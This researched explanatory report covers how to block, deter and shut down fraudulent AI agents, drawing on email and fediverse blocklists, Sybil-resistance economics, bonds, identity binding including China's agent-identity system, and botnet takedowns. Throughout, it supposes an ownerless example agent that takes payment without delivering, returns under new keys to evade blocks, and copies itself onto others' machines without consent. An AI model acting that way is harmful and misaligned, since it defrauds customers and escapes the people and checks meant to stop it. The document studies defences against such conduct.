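Suppose a mail server receives a connection from the numeric address 192.0.2.45. It reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result, 45.2.0.192.list.example, in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numeric addresses. If the sender is on the list, the lookup returns a special address such as 127.0.0.2, which means "listed" and doesn't lead to any outside computer. If not, the lookup returns an error saying the name doesn't exist. The receiving server can then reject a listed sender's message or treat the listing as one sign of spam.

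A list for agents could work the same way, using a short string computed from the agent's key instead of the numeric address. The list's operator would learn which agents each shop was checking, as happens with live certificate queries. Shops could avoid this by downloading the whole list.

The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) describes where two domain blocklists get their evidence. Spamhaus takes names from links in spam, spam senders, phishing and malware sites, and groups of names that follow a suspicious pattern. SURBL relies mostly on its own research, with contributions from internet and email providers. The study separates domains that spammers apparently registered from legitimate domains that spammers broke into. Agent blocklists need a similar distinction between agents that cheat and agents whose keys were stolen.

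How a sender gets off an email blocklist depends on the list. Some entries expire if no more spam arrives. For others, the owner of the listed address looks up the reason, fixes the problem and asks for removal, either directly or through their internet provider. Some operators have charged for faster removal, which gives them a reason to list people. A company that disagrees with a listing can also sue. In 2006, the email marketer e360 won $11.7 million in an American court after the blocklist operator Spamhaus stopped defending the case. An appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011, but a small volunteer list might not survive five years of litigation.

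Abandoned lists can also do damage. The blocklist ORDB closed in December 2006, but some mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008, it began returning "listed" for every address, so those servers rejected all their incoming mail.

### How much blocklists catch, and how often they agree

Early measurements of email blocklists gave mixed results. *An In-depth Analysis of Spam and Spammers* (2010) summarises research in which seven popular lists together contained 80% of the spam sources, and cites a study that found blocklists "remarkably ineffective" at detecting the machines relaying spam. Both results can be true, because lists can cover most established spammers and still miss machines that have only just started sending spam. A server that used only one of the seven lists would also have caught less than 80% of the sources.

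Blocklists also differ in what they include. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked 1,206,803 web domains, collected during a search for malicious advertisements, against the filtering services of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. At least one service blocked about 5,700 of the domains (0.47%), but all three blocked only seven. If agent blocklists overlapped as little, a shop that waited for every list to agree would block almost no agents, but blocking any agent that appeared on a list would mean repeating every list's mistakes.

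### Shared server lists in the fediverse

The fediverse is a network of thousands of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Many of the servers use the free software Mastodon. Administrators can't close one another's servers, but a Mastodon administrator can limit another server, which hides its posts from people who don't follow their authors, or suspend it, which ends all contact between the two servers.

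When the social network Gab moved to Mastodon's software in July 2019, many administrators blocked it because of the extremist content it hosted. Gab lost contact with much of the fediverse but kept running on its own machines for its own users. A widely blocked agent could also keep running, though it probably needs outside customers more than Gab did.

Administrators share their blocks as files that others can import. Some lists combine the decisions of several respected servers and include another server only if, say, half of them have blocked it. This protects against one administrator's grudge, but only if the decisions are independent. If five of ten servers imported the same older list, a single mistake in it will look like agreement among five administrators.

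Fediverse blocklists are also harder to correct than email blocklists. A mail server that queries a DNS list stops applying a deleted entry once its stored answer expires. A Mastodon server that imported a file keeps the block until someone removes it, even if the list's author withdrew the entry the next day. Suspension also breaks the connections between users and their followers, and lifting it doesn't restore them.

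Blocking a Mastodon server because of a few abusive users can affect thousands of people. The equivalent mistake for agents would be to block everything at one hosting company, or every agent with a credential from the same auditor.

### How an accurate list can still block mostly honest agents

When harmful agents are rare, even a low error rate can produce more wrongful blocks than correct ones. The figures below come from studies of skills, the type of instruction package that ClawHub offers. The figures for agents may differ, but the same calculation applies.

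*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%. If the same share of 100,000 agents were harmful, there would be 160 harmful agents and 99,840 honest ones.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Snyk Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 harmless ones, or about 2%. VirusTotal caught 21.6% and wrongly flagged four, or 0.1%. VirusTotal also caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills from real directories, but 81% of those skills came from two accounts, so this result mostly shows that it recognised a few campaigns.

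Let p be the share of agents that are harmful, r the share of harmful agents that a scanner catches, and f the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags. The share of blocked agents that are harmful is then pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f).

| Scanner used to build the list | Harmful agents blocked, out of 160 | Honest agents blocked, out of 99,840 | Share of blocked agents that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
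| Snyk Agent Scan's rates | 46 | 2,047 | 2% |
| VirusTotal's rates on the full test | 35 | 100 | 26% |
| VirusTotal's rates, with its better result on real skills | 141 | 100 | 58% |
| An imaginary scanner that catches everything, with 0.1% false alarms | 160 | 100 | 62% |

A scanner that is right about 98% of honest agents would therefore block about 45 of them for every harmful one. Even the imaginary scanner, which misses nothing, would produce a list on which more than a third of the agents were honest. (Four mistakes are also too few to measure VirusTotal's error rate precisely, so the true number of wrongful blocks could be well above or below 100.)

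*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a real scan. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and the researchers reviewed all 620 by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. A blocklist built automatically from the detector's flags would also have included the 220 they did not confirm.

Human review removes many of these errors, but checking the 2,093 agents flagged at Snyk's rates would take about 520 hours at 15 minutes each. Starting with agents that customers have complained about is more efficient, because a larger share of them will be harmful. Suppose 100 agents have attracted complaints with evidence, and 30 of them are harmful. At the same error rates, Snyk's scanner would flag about nine harmful agents and one or two honest ones, so about 86% of the flagged agents would be harmful instead of 2%. It would still miss 21 of the 30, so reviewers should also investigate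 the agents it doesn't flag.

### A listing procedure for agents

A blocklist based on complaints has to make false complaints difficult. The shop that paid the example agent for a catalogue should submit the agent's signed offer, the payment record and a statement that nothing arrived. The payment record shows the shop was a customer. A competitor who wanted to frame the agent would at least have to buy something from it first, which costs more than leaving a bad rating.

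Neither document proves that the agent failed to deliver. A reviewer should therefore give the agent a chance to produce a receipt or the finished work, although a warning may prompt it to move its money. If a freeze on its funds is pending, the reviewer should list the agent provisionally and hear its side afterwards. For a small payment dispute, the reviewer can wait two or three days for a reply before listing the agent.

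The blocklist entry should cover only what the evidence supports, which in this case is the key that signed the offer. Listing the registry number could hurt an innocent buyer of the registry entry, and listing the server's address could block other customers of the same hosting company. The sub-agents need their own blocklist entries, based on evidence that they took part or that the example agent controls them. Each entry should also give the reason, such as "took payment without delivering" or "key reported stolen", so that each shop can decide, for example, whether to refuse the agent entirely or deal with it but pay only on delivery.

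Shops could also publish their own refusals on a blockchain. *ERC-8107*, a proposed Ethereum standard, would let an agent record a "denial", which means it refuses to rely on another agent at all. A denial overrides other agents' endorsements, but only in the decisions of the party that made it. Others could read the denial and choose to refuse the agent too. A list that counted every denial would have the same Sybil problem as the ratings, so it should count only those from businesses whose identity the list's operator has checked.

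Every entry should have an expiry date. A provisional entry based on one complaint might last seven days, and a confirmed one 90 days, with renewal if new evidence arrives. The date should be part of the signed entry, and shops' software should ignore the entry once the date has passed. Then a forgotten copy can't block an agent for years, as imported fediverse lists can, and if a list closes down, its remaining entries will expire. But a dishonest agent can wait 90 days and start again under the same key. To reduce this risk, the list's operator can keep the old entry in a public archive and list the agent for a year if it reoffends.

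An appeal should go to someone other than the reviewer who approved the entry, and a decision should come within a few days, because a wrongly listed agent loses business while it waits. The agent can usually prove that it is the one listed by signing a fresh string with its key. If the dispute is about a stolen key, the owner needs other evidence, such as a signature from a separate key that controls the registry entry, or confirmation from the auditor who inspected the agent.

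If an appeal succeeds, the blocklist's operator should publish a signed withdrawal, and shops' software should apply it as automatically as it applies new blocks. The blocklist's operator should also publish how many entries it has reversed and have someone recheck a random sample of the rest. Many wrongly listed agent operators will never appeal, so counting only successful appeals would make the list look more accurate than it is.

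## Keeping a blocked agent from returning under a new identity

When a shop blocks the example agent's key, the agent can register a new one for a few cents and return to the same shop as a newcomer, with its program and money intact.

People banned from internet services have long returned under new accounts. Ford and Strauss (2008) describe a user who loses a free email account for sending spam and opens another. They blame this on disposable accounts rather than anonymity. A website can punish an anonymous user if that user can't easily replace the account.

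### Why strangers can pose as several parties

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that a computer on a network practically can't tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties unless a trusted authority vouches for them.

The only direct test is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a shop could send each newcomer a random string and ask for text to add before and after it, so that a hash of the whole ends in a certain number of zeros. The newcomer has to find the text by trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the average work, while the shop can check an answer in one step.

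Suppose the weakest honest agent's computer needs one minute to solve the puzzle. An agent that rents a machine 100 times as fast can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 agents. If the shop tests newcomers as they arrive instead of all at once, even an agent with the weakest computer can pass as 1,440 agents in a day. A blocked agent needs only one new identity at a time, so the puzzle delays its return by at most a minute.

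A test of storage space can last longer. The shop gives each agent a large file and keeps asking for random excerpts. But Douceur points out that the file would have to fill most of the agent's storage, which would interfere with its work.

These tests would work only if all parties had nearly equal resources and everyone tested all identities at the same time, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system. He also warns that a system that appears to have no authority may depend on one indirectly. For instance, a shop that accepts only agents with their own domain names relies on the organisations that allocate those names.

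### Distrust of newcomers as the price of free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names freely. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains or loses. After each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but not who is behind it.

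With permanent names, the players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 extra now and loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, the cheater avoids this loss by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large market someone makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

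Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again. If a share α of players is new in each round, the market loses α/(2 − α) of what it would gain from full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when 10% of players are new and about 11% when 20% are.

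Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better than distrusting newcomers in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes. The proof covers markets where fewer than 30% of players are new in each round. When new names are free, honest newcomers are distrusted too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

The dues can be fairly mild. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Similarly, a shop can pay new agents only after they deliver. But if operators create a fresh agent for every job, a rule meant for a few newcomers will apply to nearly every agent.

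### When blocking deters cheating

Suppose the example agent can gain G dollars by taking payment and delivering nothing. Let p be the probability that shops catch it and block its key. It then has to pay c for a new identity, and it loses income of L before customers trust that identity as much as the old one. Cheating therefore costs it p(c + L) on average, and blocking deters it only if

G < p(c + L).

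This condition assumes that the agent, or the operator directing it, weighs gains against losses. A hijacked or malfunctioning agent may continue even at a loss. The condition also assumes that the agent keeps what it took and that nobody prosecutes its operator.

If shops catch half of all cheating and new agents get as much work as old ones, blocking deters only cheating that gains an agent less than 2.5 cents when registration costs five cents. If the agent instead has to post a $500 bond, which it loses when caught, blocking deters cheating that gains it up to $250.

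| Situation | p | c | L | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-cent registration | 1/2 | $0.05 | $0 | 2.5 cents |
| Five-cent registration, every cheat caught | 1 | $0.05 | $0 | 5 cents |
| Five-cent registration, $100 a week less income for three weeks | 1/2 | $0.05 | $300 | About $150 |
| $500 bond | 1/2 | $500 | $0 | $250 |
| $500 bond, $100 a week less income for three weeks | 1/2 | $500 | $300 | $400 |
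| $500 bond, one cheat in ten caught | 1/10 | $500 | $0 | $50 |

Building up trust can therefore cost far more than registering. But Xiong and colleagues found that an agent can forge good ratings for cents, so L is close to zero wherever customers rely on the registry's average ratings.

G can also be much larger than the price of one job. If ten shops each pay $150 in advance before the first one complains, the agent gains $1,500. With p at one half and no loss of income, deterring this would take a bond of $3,000.

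*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem with an agent that can, at each point, either work honestly or take part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A good reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal at once. A long record of honest small jobs is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe with a large advance payment.

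Shops can reduce G directly by holding back payment. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, lets a client hold the payment in a smart contract until an evaluator releases or refunds it. If the evaluator is honest, an agent that delivers nothing isn't paid.

### Bonds that an agent can forfeit

A bond has to stay locked until customers have had time to complain. If a shop usually takes two weeks to notice that a catalogue is missing or useless, the agent shouldn't be able to withdraw its $500 until at least two weeks after its last job. Otherwise it can cheat, withdraw the bond and post the same money under a new key.

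Someone also has to decide when the agent forfeits its bond. A smart contract can hold the bond, but it can't judge whether a catalogue is any good. Friedman and Resnick note that a plain entry fee needs no judge, since nobody gets it back. A market that uses bonds could name an arbitrator in advance, but a corrupt arbitrator could take honest agents' money, and competitors could file false complaints to make an agent forfeit its bond.

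A cautious arbitrator might therefore take only part of the bond. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of agents, assumes that the market catches 80.5% of cheats and takes 33% of the bond each time. The expected penalty is then about 27% of the bond, so the bond has to be about 3.8 times the possible gain to deter cheating. A $500 bond would deter cheating for gains of up to about $133.

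*AgentCity* also requires a separate registration deposit for each identity, equal to 10% of the job's value, so someone who creates ten fake agents has to lock up the job's full value. This helps against an attacker who needs many identities at once, but much less against a blocked agent that returns under one new key, especially if it can recover its old deposit first.

Bonds exclude people with little money. A $500 deposit may keep out a student's honest first agent but barely deter a well-funded fraudster. In Friedman and Resnick's example of entry fees, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so a fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating keeps the poor out altogether. An honest firm with 1,000 agents would also have to tie up $500,000 in deposits. Gatta and colleagues add that larger stakes can affect how much effort honest agents put into their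 work.

A blocked agent can also return by buying a registry entry with a good record instead of building its own, because entries are transferable. L therefore can't be higher than the price of such an entry. The bond is harder to avoid this way, because the seller will want to recover the $500 in the price, so the buyer still has $500 at risk.

### Proofs of personhood

A proof of personhood shows that a real person is behind an identity and hasn't used up their allowance of identities. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes several systems. Idena, a blockchain, gives participants a test meant to tell people from machines. Humanode uses 3D face scans, and other systems scan the iris. The person can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold a credential without revealing who they are.

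Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs one identifier for them in each "arena", such as a single auction site. It signs without seeing the identifier, like someone signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without requiring dues from newcomers.

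Ford and Strauss propose handing out identities at social events that people attend in person. If all the events were held at the same time, nobody could attend two. That would amount to the simultaneous test that Douceur considered impractical for computers.

An agent can't pass these tests on its own because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, it has no body to scan and copying its abilities takes almost no resources. A person therefore has to lend it a credential. *Clear Human Web* (2026) allows this but limits each person to k identities per site in a given period. If k is three, a blocked agent can return twice before its owner runs out of identities for that period.

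There is no money to forfeit, so each shop decides for itself whom to block, and the issuer decides who counts as a separate person. People who can't or won't give a scan are left out. Someone whose identity is stolen or mistakenly blocked may be unable to get another.

The main weakness is that people can rent out their identities. Idena's experience casts doubt on Friedman and Resnick's expectation that most people would be very reluctant to let others use their true identities. According to *Clear Human Web*, hidden operators ran whole pools of Idena accounts, and the people who had passed the tests got at most a payment for handing over their keys. In May 2022, 23 parties held roughly 40% of all accounts, and possibly more.

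*Clear Human Web* also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks. The tasks include credential fraud and getting around login checks, and the median payment is $25. If a rented identity cost that much and shops caught half of all cheats, a proof of personhood would deter cheating only for gains of up to $12.50. The price might rise if many agents needed replacements, since each person has only k identities to rent out per site.

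### Vouching by established agents

A shop could instead accept a newcomer if enough established agents vouch for it. Suppose it requires three and has already accepted the example agent and its two sub-agents. Those three can vouch for any number of new identities, which can then vouch for others. Douceur shows that this is possible whenever dishonest parties control enough accepted identities to meet the threshold.

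Vouching can fail even if every established agent is honest. Suppose 100 honest agents test newcomers with puzzles at different times, and a shop accepts anyone with five vouchers. An attacker with one slow computer can show a different identity to each group of five, solve the puzzles one group at a time and get 20 identities accepted.

Vouching is a better safeguard if the agents who vouch for a newcomer lose something when it cheats. If three agents each risk $100, they have in effect posted a $300 bond for the newcomer, and someone has to judge when they forfeit it. If one operator owns all three agents and the newcomer, that operator has posted the whole bond itself, which still deters some cheating. Vouching puts honest newcomers without contacts at a disadvantage, and a dishonest agent can pay established agents to vouch for it.

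### Binding agents to a registered person or firm

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes admitting an agent to a market only if its key is tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same rule would apply to agents created by other agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry, which doesn't exist yet, where a customer could check an agent's signature in milliseconds and trace the legal entity behind it.

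Binding an agent's key to its owner raises the penalty for cheating in two ways. A court can order the owner to pay damages, which may be far more than c + L. A market can also block the owner instead of the key, so the owner can't return by starting another agent.

The registrar decides who may register, and a court or the market's operator decides on penalties. An agent without an owner, like the example agent, can't join, but neither can people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that binding requires someone to collect information about users and may not suit every use of agents. It predicts that online platforms will drive adoption, partly because they want to keep out fake accounts.

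A fraudster can get around binding by paying someone else to register or by setting up a shell company. If a new shell company costs $200 and its real owner stays hidden, c is $200.

### China's national agent-identity layer

A government-run system in China is meant to bind agents to people without telling the agents' customers who those people are. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Most of them work for the institutions behind the system, and He's company holds a stake in the joint venture that runs it. They wrote before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no performance measurements.

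To register, a person opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a government body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends them to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks their identity and face. The ministry then confirms to SIC that the person is real and sends a reference number, but not their name. The same person always gets the same number through SIC and a different one through any other service.

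SIC gives the person a DID. The person then installs SIC's connecting software and registers the public key of each agent they run. For each key, SIC issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. When the agent calls a service that requires such a credential, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential, and the service keeps a record. The process for companies is similar, but uses the national register of organisations instead of the ministry.

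| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the person's DID, and the agents' keys and names | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which issues agents' names | Each agent's name, address and public key | The reference number and the person's name |
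| A shop | The agent's identifier, and that a verified person or firm is behind it | Who that is, and which other agents they run |

To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel SIC to hand over the reference number, then compel the ministry to look up the name. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. A thief who broke into only one of the databases couldn't match names to agents. But the barrier is legal rather than mathematical, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone in the system. Neither body notifies the person. Each can log its own step, but no single body can currently combine the logs to check for abuse.

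The shared reference number also lets SIC cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name. Suppose someone runs three registered agents and one of them defrauds a shop. SIC can revoke the credentials under that person's number, and any service that requires proof will refuse all three agents at their next call. If the person tries to register another agent, the request comes under the same DID, so SIC can refuse it. A new face check wouldn't help, because the ministry would send SIC the same number.

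The defrauded shop can't request a blocklisting itself. Only authorised government agencies can, and they must do so formally. SIC has the technical means to act alone, but its procedures forbid it. He and colleagues leave open which agencies qualify, whether a blocklisting revokes existing credentials or only prevents new registrations, how a blocked person could appeal, and whether anyone will publish figures on how often people are blocklisted. They call the power to blocklist a "pseudonymous kill switch" and say it needs the same safeguards as the power to identify people.

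Without a government request, a shop can block one agent, but the owner can register another without a new face check, and the shop can't tell that the two are connected. He and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens bans and reputations. One remedy would be to give each shop its own permanent number for each person, much like Friedman and Resnick's identifier for each arena. Shops could then block a person without knowing their name, though each shop could also see which of the agents it deals with belong to the same owner.

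SIC can already see this across all services because every agent a person registers is linked to the same reference number. A separate number for each agent would prevent this profiling but make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once.

He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, as has happened with other real-name systems. One recruit who passes the face check can register any number of agents, and a legal authority that traces those agents will find the recruit, not the person who paid. Blocklisting would still stop all the agents under that recruit's number, so the fraudster would have to find another recruit. In the deterrence condition, c is roughly the price of a recruit, but only if a government agency makes the request.

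Registration is also voluntary under present law, so the example agent could stay unregistered and use only services that don't ask for proof. The pressure to register therefore depends on how many services ask for it.

China has several other identity schemes for agents. 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, report for the state broadcaster that a separate set of national standards had led to more than 2,000 agent identity codes by July. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, began trials of its own network in Beijing and then Xiamen, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched another platform, which IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes as a "digital passport" for agents. Unless these schemes share their blocklists, a person cut off from one could register agents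 with another. According to He and colleagues, countries also have no agreements yet to recognise one another's agent identities, so a foreign shop has no established way to rely on a Chinese blocklisting.

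## Cutting off domain names and servers: lessons from botnets

The example agent can stay out of every identity scheme, but customers still find it through an ordinary domain name, and its program runs on a rented server. Police and security companies have long taken domain names and servers away from hostile programs, mostly botnets.

A botnet is a group of computers, called bots, that someone has infected with the same malicious program and controls remotely. The bots send spam, steal bank passwords or help flood websites with traffic, usually without the computers' owners noticing. They get their orders from a command server, which they find by looking up a domain name or asking other bots.

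Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for halting an agent that has copied itself onto many machines without their owners' consent. In both cases, copies of one program run on many machines whose owners don't know it, and the person in control won't switch the program off.

An important difference between bots and agents is that an agent may not need orders. A bot that can't reach its command server stays infected but mostly does nothing, so defenders can disable a million bots by cutting one link. If the example agent loses its domain name, new customers can't reach its online shop, but it can still finish the jobs it has and write to old customers from another address. Its nearest equivalent to a command server is the paid model, which it consults at every step.

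The example agent is also easier to stop than a botnet because it runs on one rented server, and the hosting company can end the contract. Nobody has a contract with all the owners of the computers in a botnet, who may be a million strangers.

### How a domain takedown works

Two kinds of company can break the link between a domain name and a server: the registrar, which sold the name to its user, and the domain registry, which keeps the master list for a whole ending, such as .com. (Domain registries are unrelated to the registries in which agents list themselves.) To look up a name, a program first queries the domain registry to find which servers handle that name, then queries those servers for the numeric address.

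A full takedown has six steps, though many cases end after the second.

1. Someone collects evidence. For a fake bank page, this means the page's complete address and a screenshot showing which bank it imitates.
2. The registrar investigates and can put the name on hold, which removes it from the master list. It can also lock the name so that the user can't move it to another registrar.
3. The domain registry can apply a hold of its own, for instance if the names are spread over many registrars.
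4. If a company refuses to act, or if police want to take over the name instead of only suspending it, they ask a court for an order.
5. The new controller points the name at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. Infected computers then report to the sinkhole instead of the criminals, which shows defenders how many there are and at which network addresses.
6. Internet providers use those addresses to warn the owners, who remove the infection.

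A hold on a domain name doesn't take effect everywhere immediately, because the servers that look up names keep copies of earlier answers. For .com, a copy can last up to two days. The agent's server also keeps running, and anyone who saved its IP address may still be able to reach it.

If defenders sinkholed the example agent's domain, its visitors would be customers instead of infected computers. The sinkhole could show them a warning, but it would also receive whatever their software sent, such as unpublished catalogues or payment details. The people running the sinkhole would need to agree beforehand on which data to keep and who may see it.

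### What registrars have had to do since 2024

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system and has contracts with domain registrars and registries. Since 5 April 2024, those contracts have required a registrar with actionable evidence of "DNS abuse" to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. A registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself.

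ICANN's *Advisory* on the new rules defines actionable evidence as enough readily available information for a reasonable judgement. It sets no deadline, but gives two examples. In the first, a new customer's five-day-old domain shows only a fake bank login, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the second, someone has put a fake page on one part of a car dealer's three-year-old domain. The registrar can only suspend the whole domain, which would cut off the company's email and all its franchisees, so within three business days it tells the company to remove the page by a certain date.

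DNS abuse covers only malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers one of these. Taking payment for a catalogue and delivering nothing isn't DNS abuse. The shop can still complain, and the registrar has to investigate, but the 2024 duty to stop the abuse doesn't apply. The duty would apply if the agent imitated a bank, and probably also if it used the domain to install copies of itself on other people's computers, since ICANN defines malware partly by the user's lack of consent. The botnet definition fits less well because it requires a remote attacker in control, and an agent acting alone may not have one.

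Enforcement began quickly but rarely ends in penalties. In the first two months, registrars suspended 2,528 domains and disabled 328 phishing websites in response to ICANN's inquiries, according to ICANN (2024). ICANN (2026) counted 463 investigations and four formal breach notices under the new rules by 5 December 2025. It sent a fifth notice in January to a registrar that had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly used for investment and cryptocurrency fraud, so complaints about ordinary fraud can lead to formal action. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* gives later totals of nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 abusive domains dealt with.

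ICANN's strongest sanction is to end a registrar's accreditation, which it did to the Estonian company behind Trustname.com, effective 11 September 2026. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) reports that the company had received four breach notices between June and August. Although three months is fast for ending a business, it is a long wait for a victim of one of its customers.

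DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) found that registrars and domain registries got faster at acting on abuse between September 2024 and March 2025, but only gradually. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) says that between 70% and over 80% of the complaints ICANN closed led to no investigation. Some lacked evidence, and others concerned domains with country endings such as .de, which ICANN's contracts don't cover.

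Replacing a suspended name is cheap. The same report cites research in which nearly half of maliciously registered domains cost $2 or less. A registrar that finds one abusive domain doesn't have to check the customer's others, so an attacker with 50 names may lose only one name per complaint. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), from ICANN's policy body for endings such as .com, proposes to make that check compulsory. The check would cover only the customer's names at that registrar, so a customer who splits 50 names evenly among ten registrars would still lose at most five per complaint.

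### Conficker and the race to register names first

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 random-looking domain names, the same on every machine, and tried to contact them. The worm's unknown author could run the same calculation and register one of the names so that the infected computers would connect to it. Taking down a name from the previous day's list had no effect because the computers were already using a new list.

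Researchers worked out the formula that generated Conficker's domain names and began registering the names before whoever controlled the botnet could. The same tactic had worked against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, for about two weeks, until the security company FireEye could no longer afford it and the criminals regained control. At first, one small firm registered 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, and ICANN waived its fees. When they announced the group, they had already taken every Conficker name for the next ten days.

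Conficker's author responded with a version that chose from 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings. At an assumed price of $10 each, registering them all would have cost $500,000 a day. Domain registries could block the names without buying them, but defenders had less than three weeks to persuade organisations in over 100 countries to help. Most agreed, though some country registries wanted a court order first. Piscitello (2010), who recounts this in *Conficker Summary and Review*, concludes that blocking names doesn't scale, because more names mean more chances for error and more organisations to coordinate.

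The arithmetic supports him. Defenders who overlook one name in 1,000 would miss one every four days if there were 250 names a day, but 50 every day if there were 50,000. The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach infected computers, because each one tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. One registered name would reach about 1% of them in a day, and a new name every day for a month would reach about 26% (1 − 0.99^30).

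The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the defenders missed two names, on March 10 and 17, 2009, and more computers picked up the new version. They also took down a few legitimate websites whose names happened to match the formula. The owners complained and got their sites back promptly. In China, according to some analysts, the authorities took over matching names without checking who owned them.

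The group's members consider the operation a success because it kept the author from regaining control of most of the botnet. But the newest version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 it used this to install fake antivirus software. Cleanup went badly, and a year after the worm appeared, the Rendon Group estimated that between five million and 13 million computers had the two earliest versions. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw before the worm existed, but many owners never installed the patch.

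An agent's next domain name is harder to predict than a botnet's. A botnet needs a formula because its bots have to work out the new name without being told. The example agent can pick any free name when it needs one and then tell its customers and sub-agents, so defenders have no list of names to register in advance.

### Gameover Zeus and the cost of keeping control

Gameover Zeus stole banking passwords and relied mainly on a network without a central server. Each bot kept a list of other bots and exchanged data with them. If it couldn't reach any of them, it used generated domain names instead. Important commands carried a digital signature, so defenders couldn't simply send the bots an order to stop. Hunton, a law firm, cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States.

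Defenders therefore had to attack three things at once. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, they calculated the fallback names and pointed them at sinkholes. They spread a false list of contacts through the network, so the bots gradually lost touch with their controllers and could reach only the sinkhole. They also took the servers behind the network offline. If they had left any of the three working, the criminals might have used it to rebuild the other two.

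The takeover happened on 30 May 2014. FedScoop's *Justice Department targets global cybercrime botnet* put the losses from Gameover Zeus and a related scheme, Cryptolocker, at more than $100 million. Cryptolocker locked people's files and demanded a ransom, but it had to contact its own servers before it could lock anything. In July the Justice Department reported that it could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers. Cutting the connection had stopped the harm even on machines that nobody had cleaned. This would not work as well against an agent that can do its damage with the tools already on its server.

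Defenders also have to control a botnet's domain names for as long as computers remain infected. The Shadowserver Foundation, which collected data on the infected computers so that their owners could be warned, described the takeover as a continuing operation. For Avalanche, a criminal network that police dismantled in 2016, defenders seized, blocked or sinkholed about 800,000 names each year from 2016 to 2019, with help from more than 40 domain registries. ICANN reports that police had to return to court every year for orders covering the next year's names, then send those orders to every registry.

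No central office passes on such lists. A proposal to create one was still waiting to be added to the policy agenda in June 2026, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN.

### Emotet and the police uninstaller

Police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its command servers, which had controlled about 1.6 million computers over the previous ten months. German federal police then used those servers to send the infected computers a replacement program that immediately cut them off from the criminals and was set to remove Emotet on 25 April. The delay presumably gave organisations time to look for other malware that Emotet had let in, which the replacement didn't remove.

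In November 2021, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The seizure and the uninstaller had cleaned the machines and kept Emotet away for about ten months, but enough people still had the code and the criminal contacts to start again.

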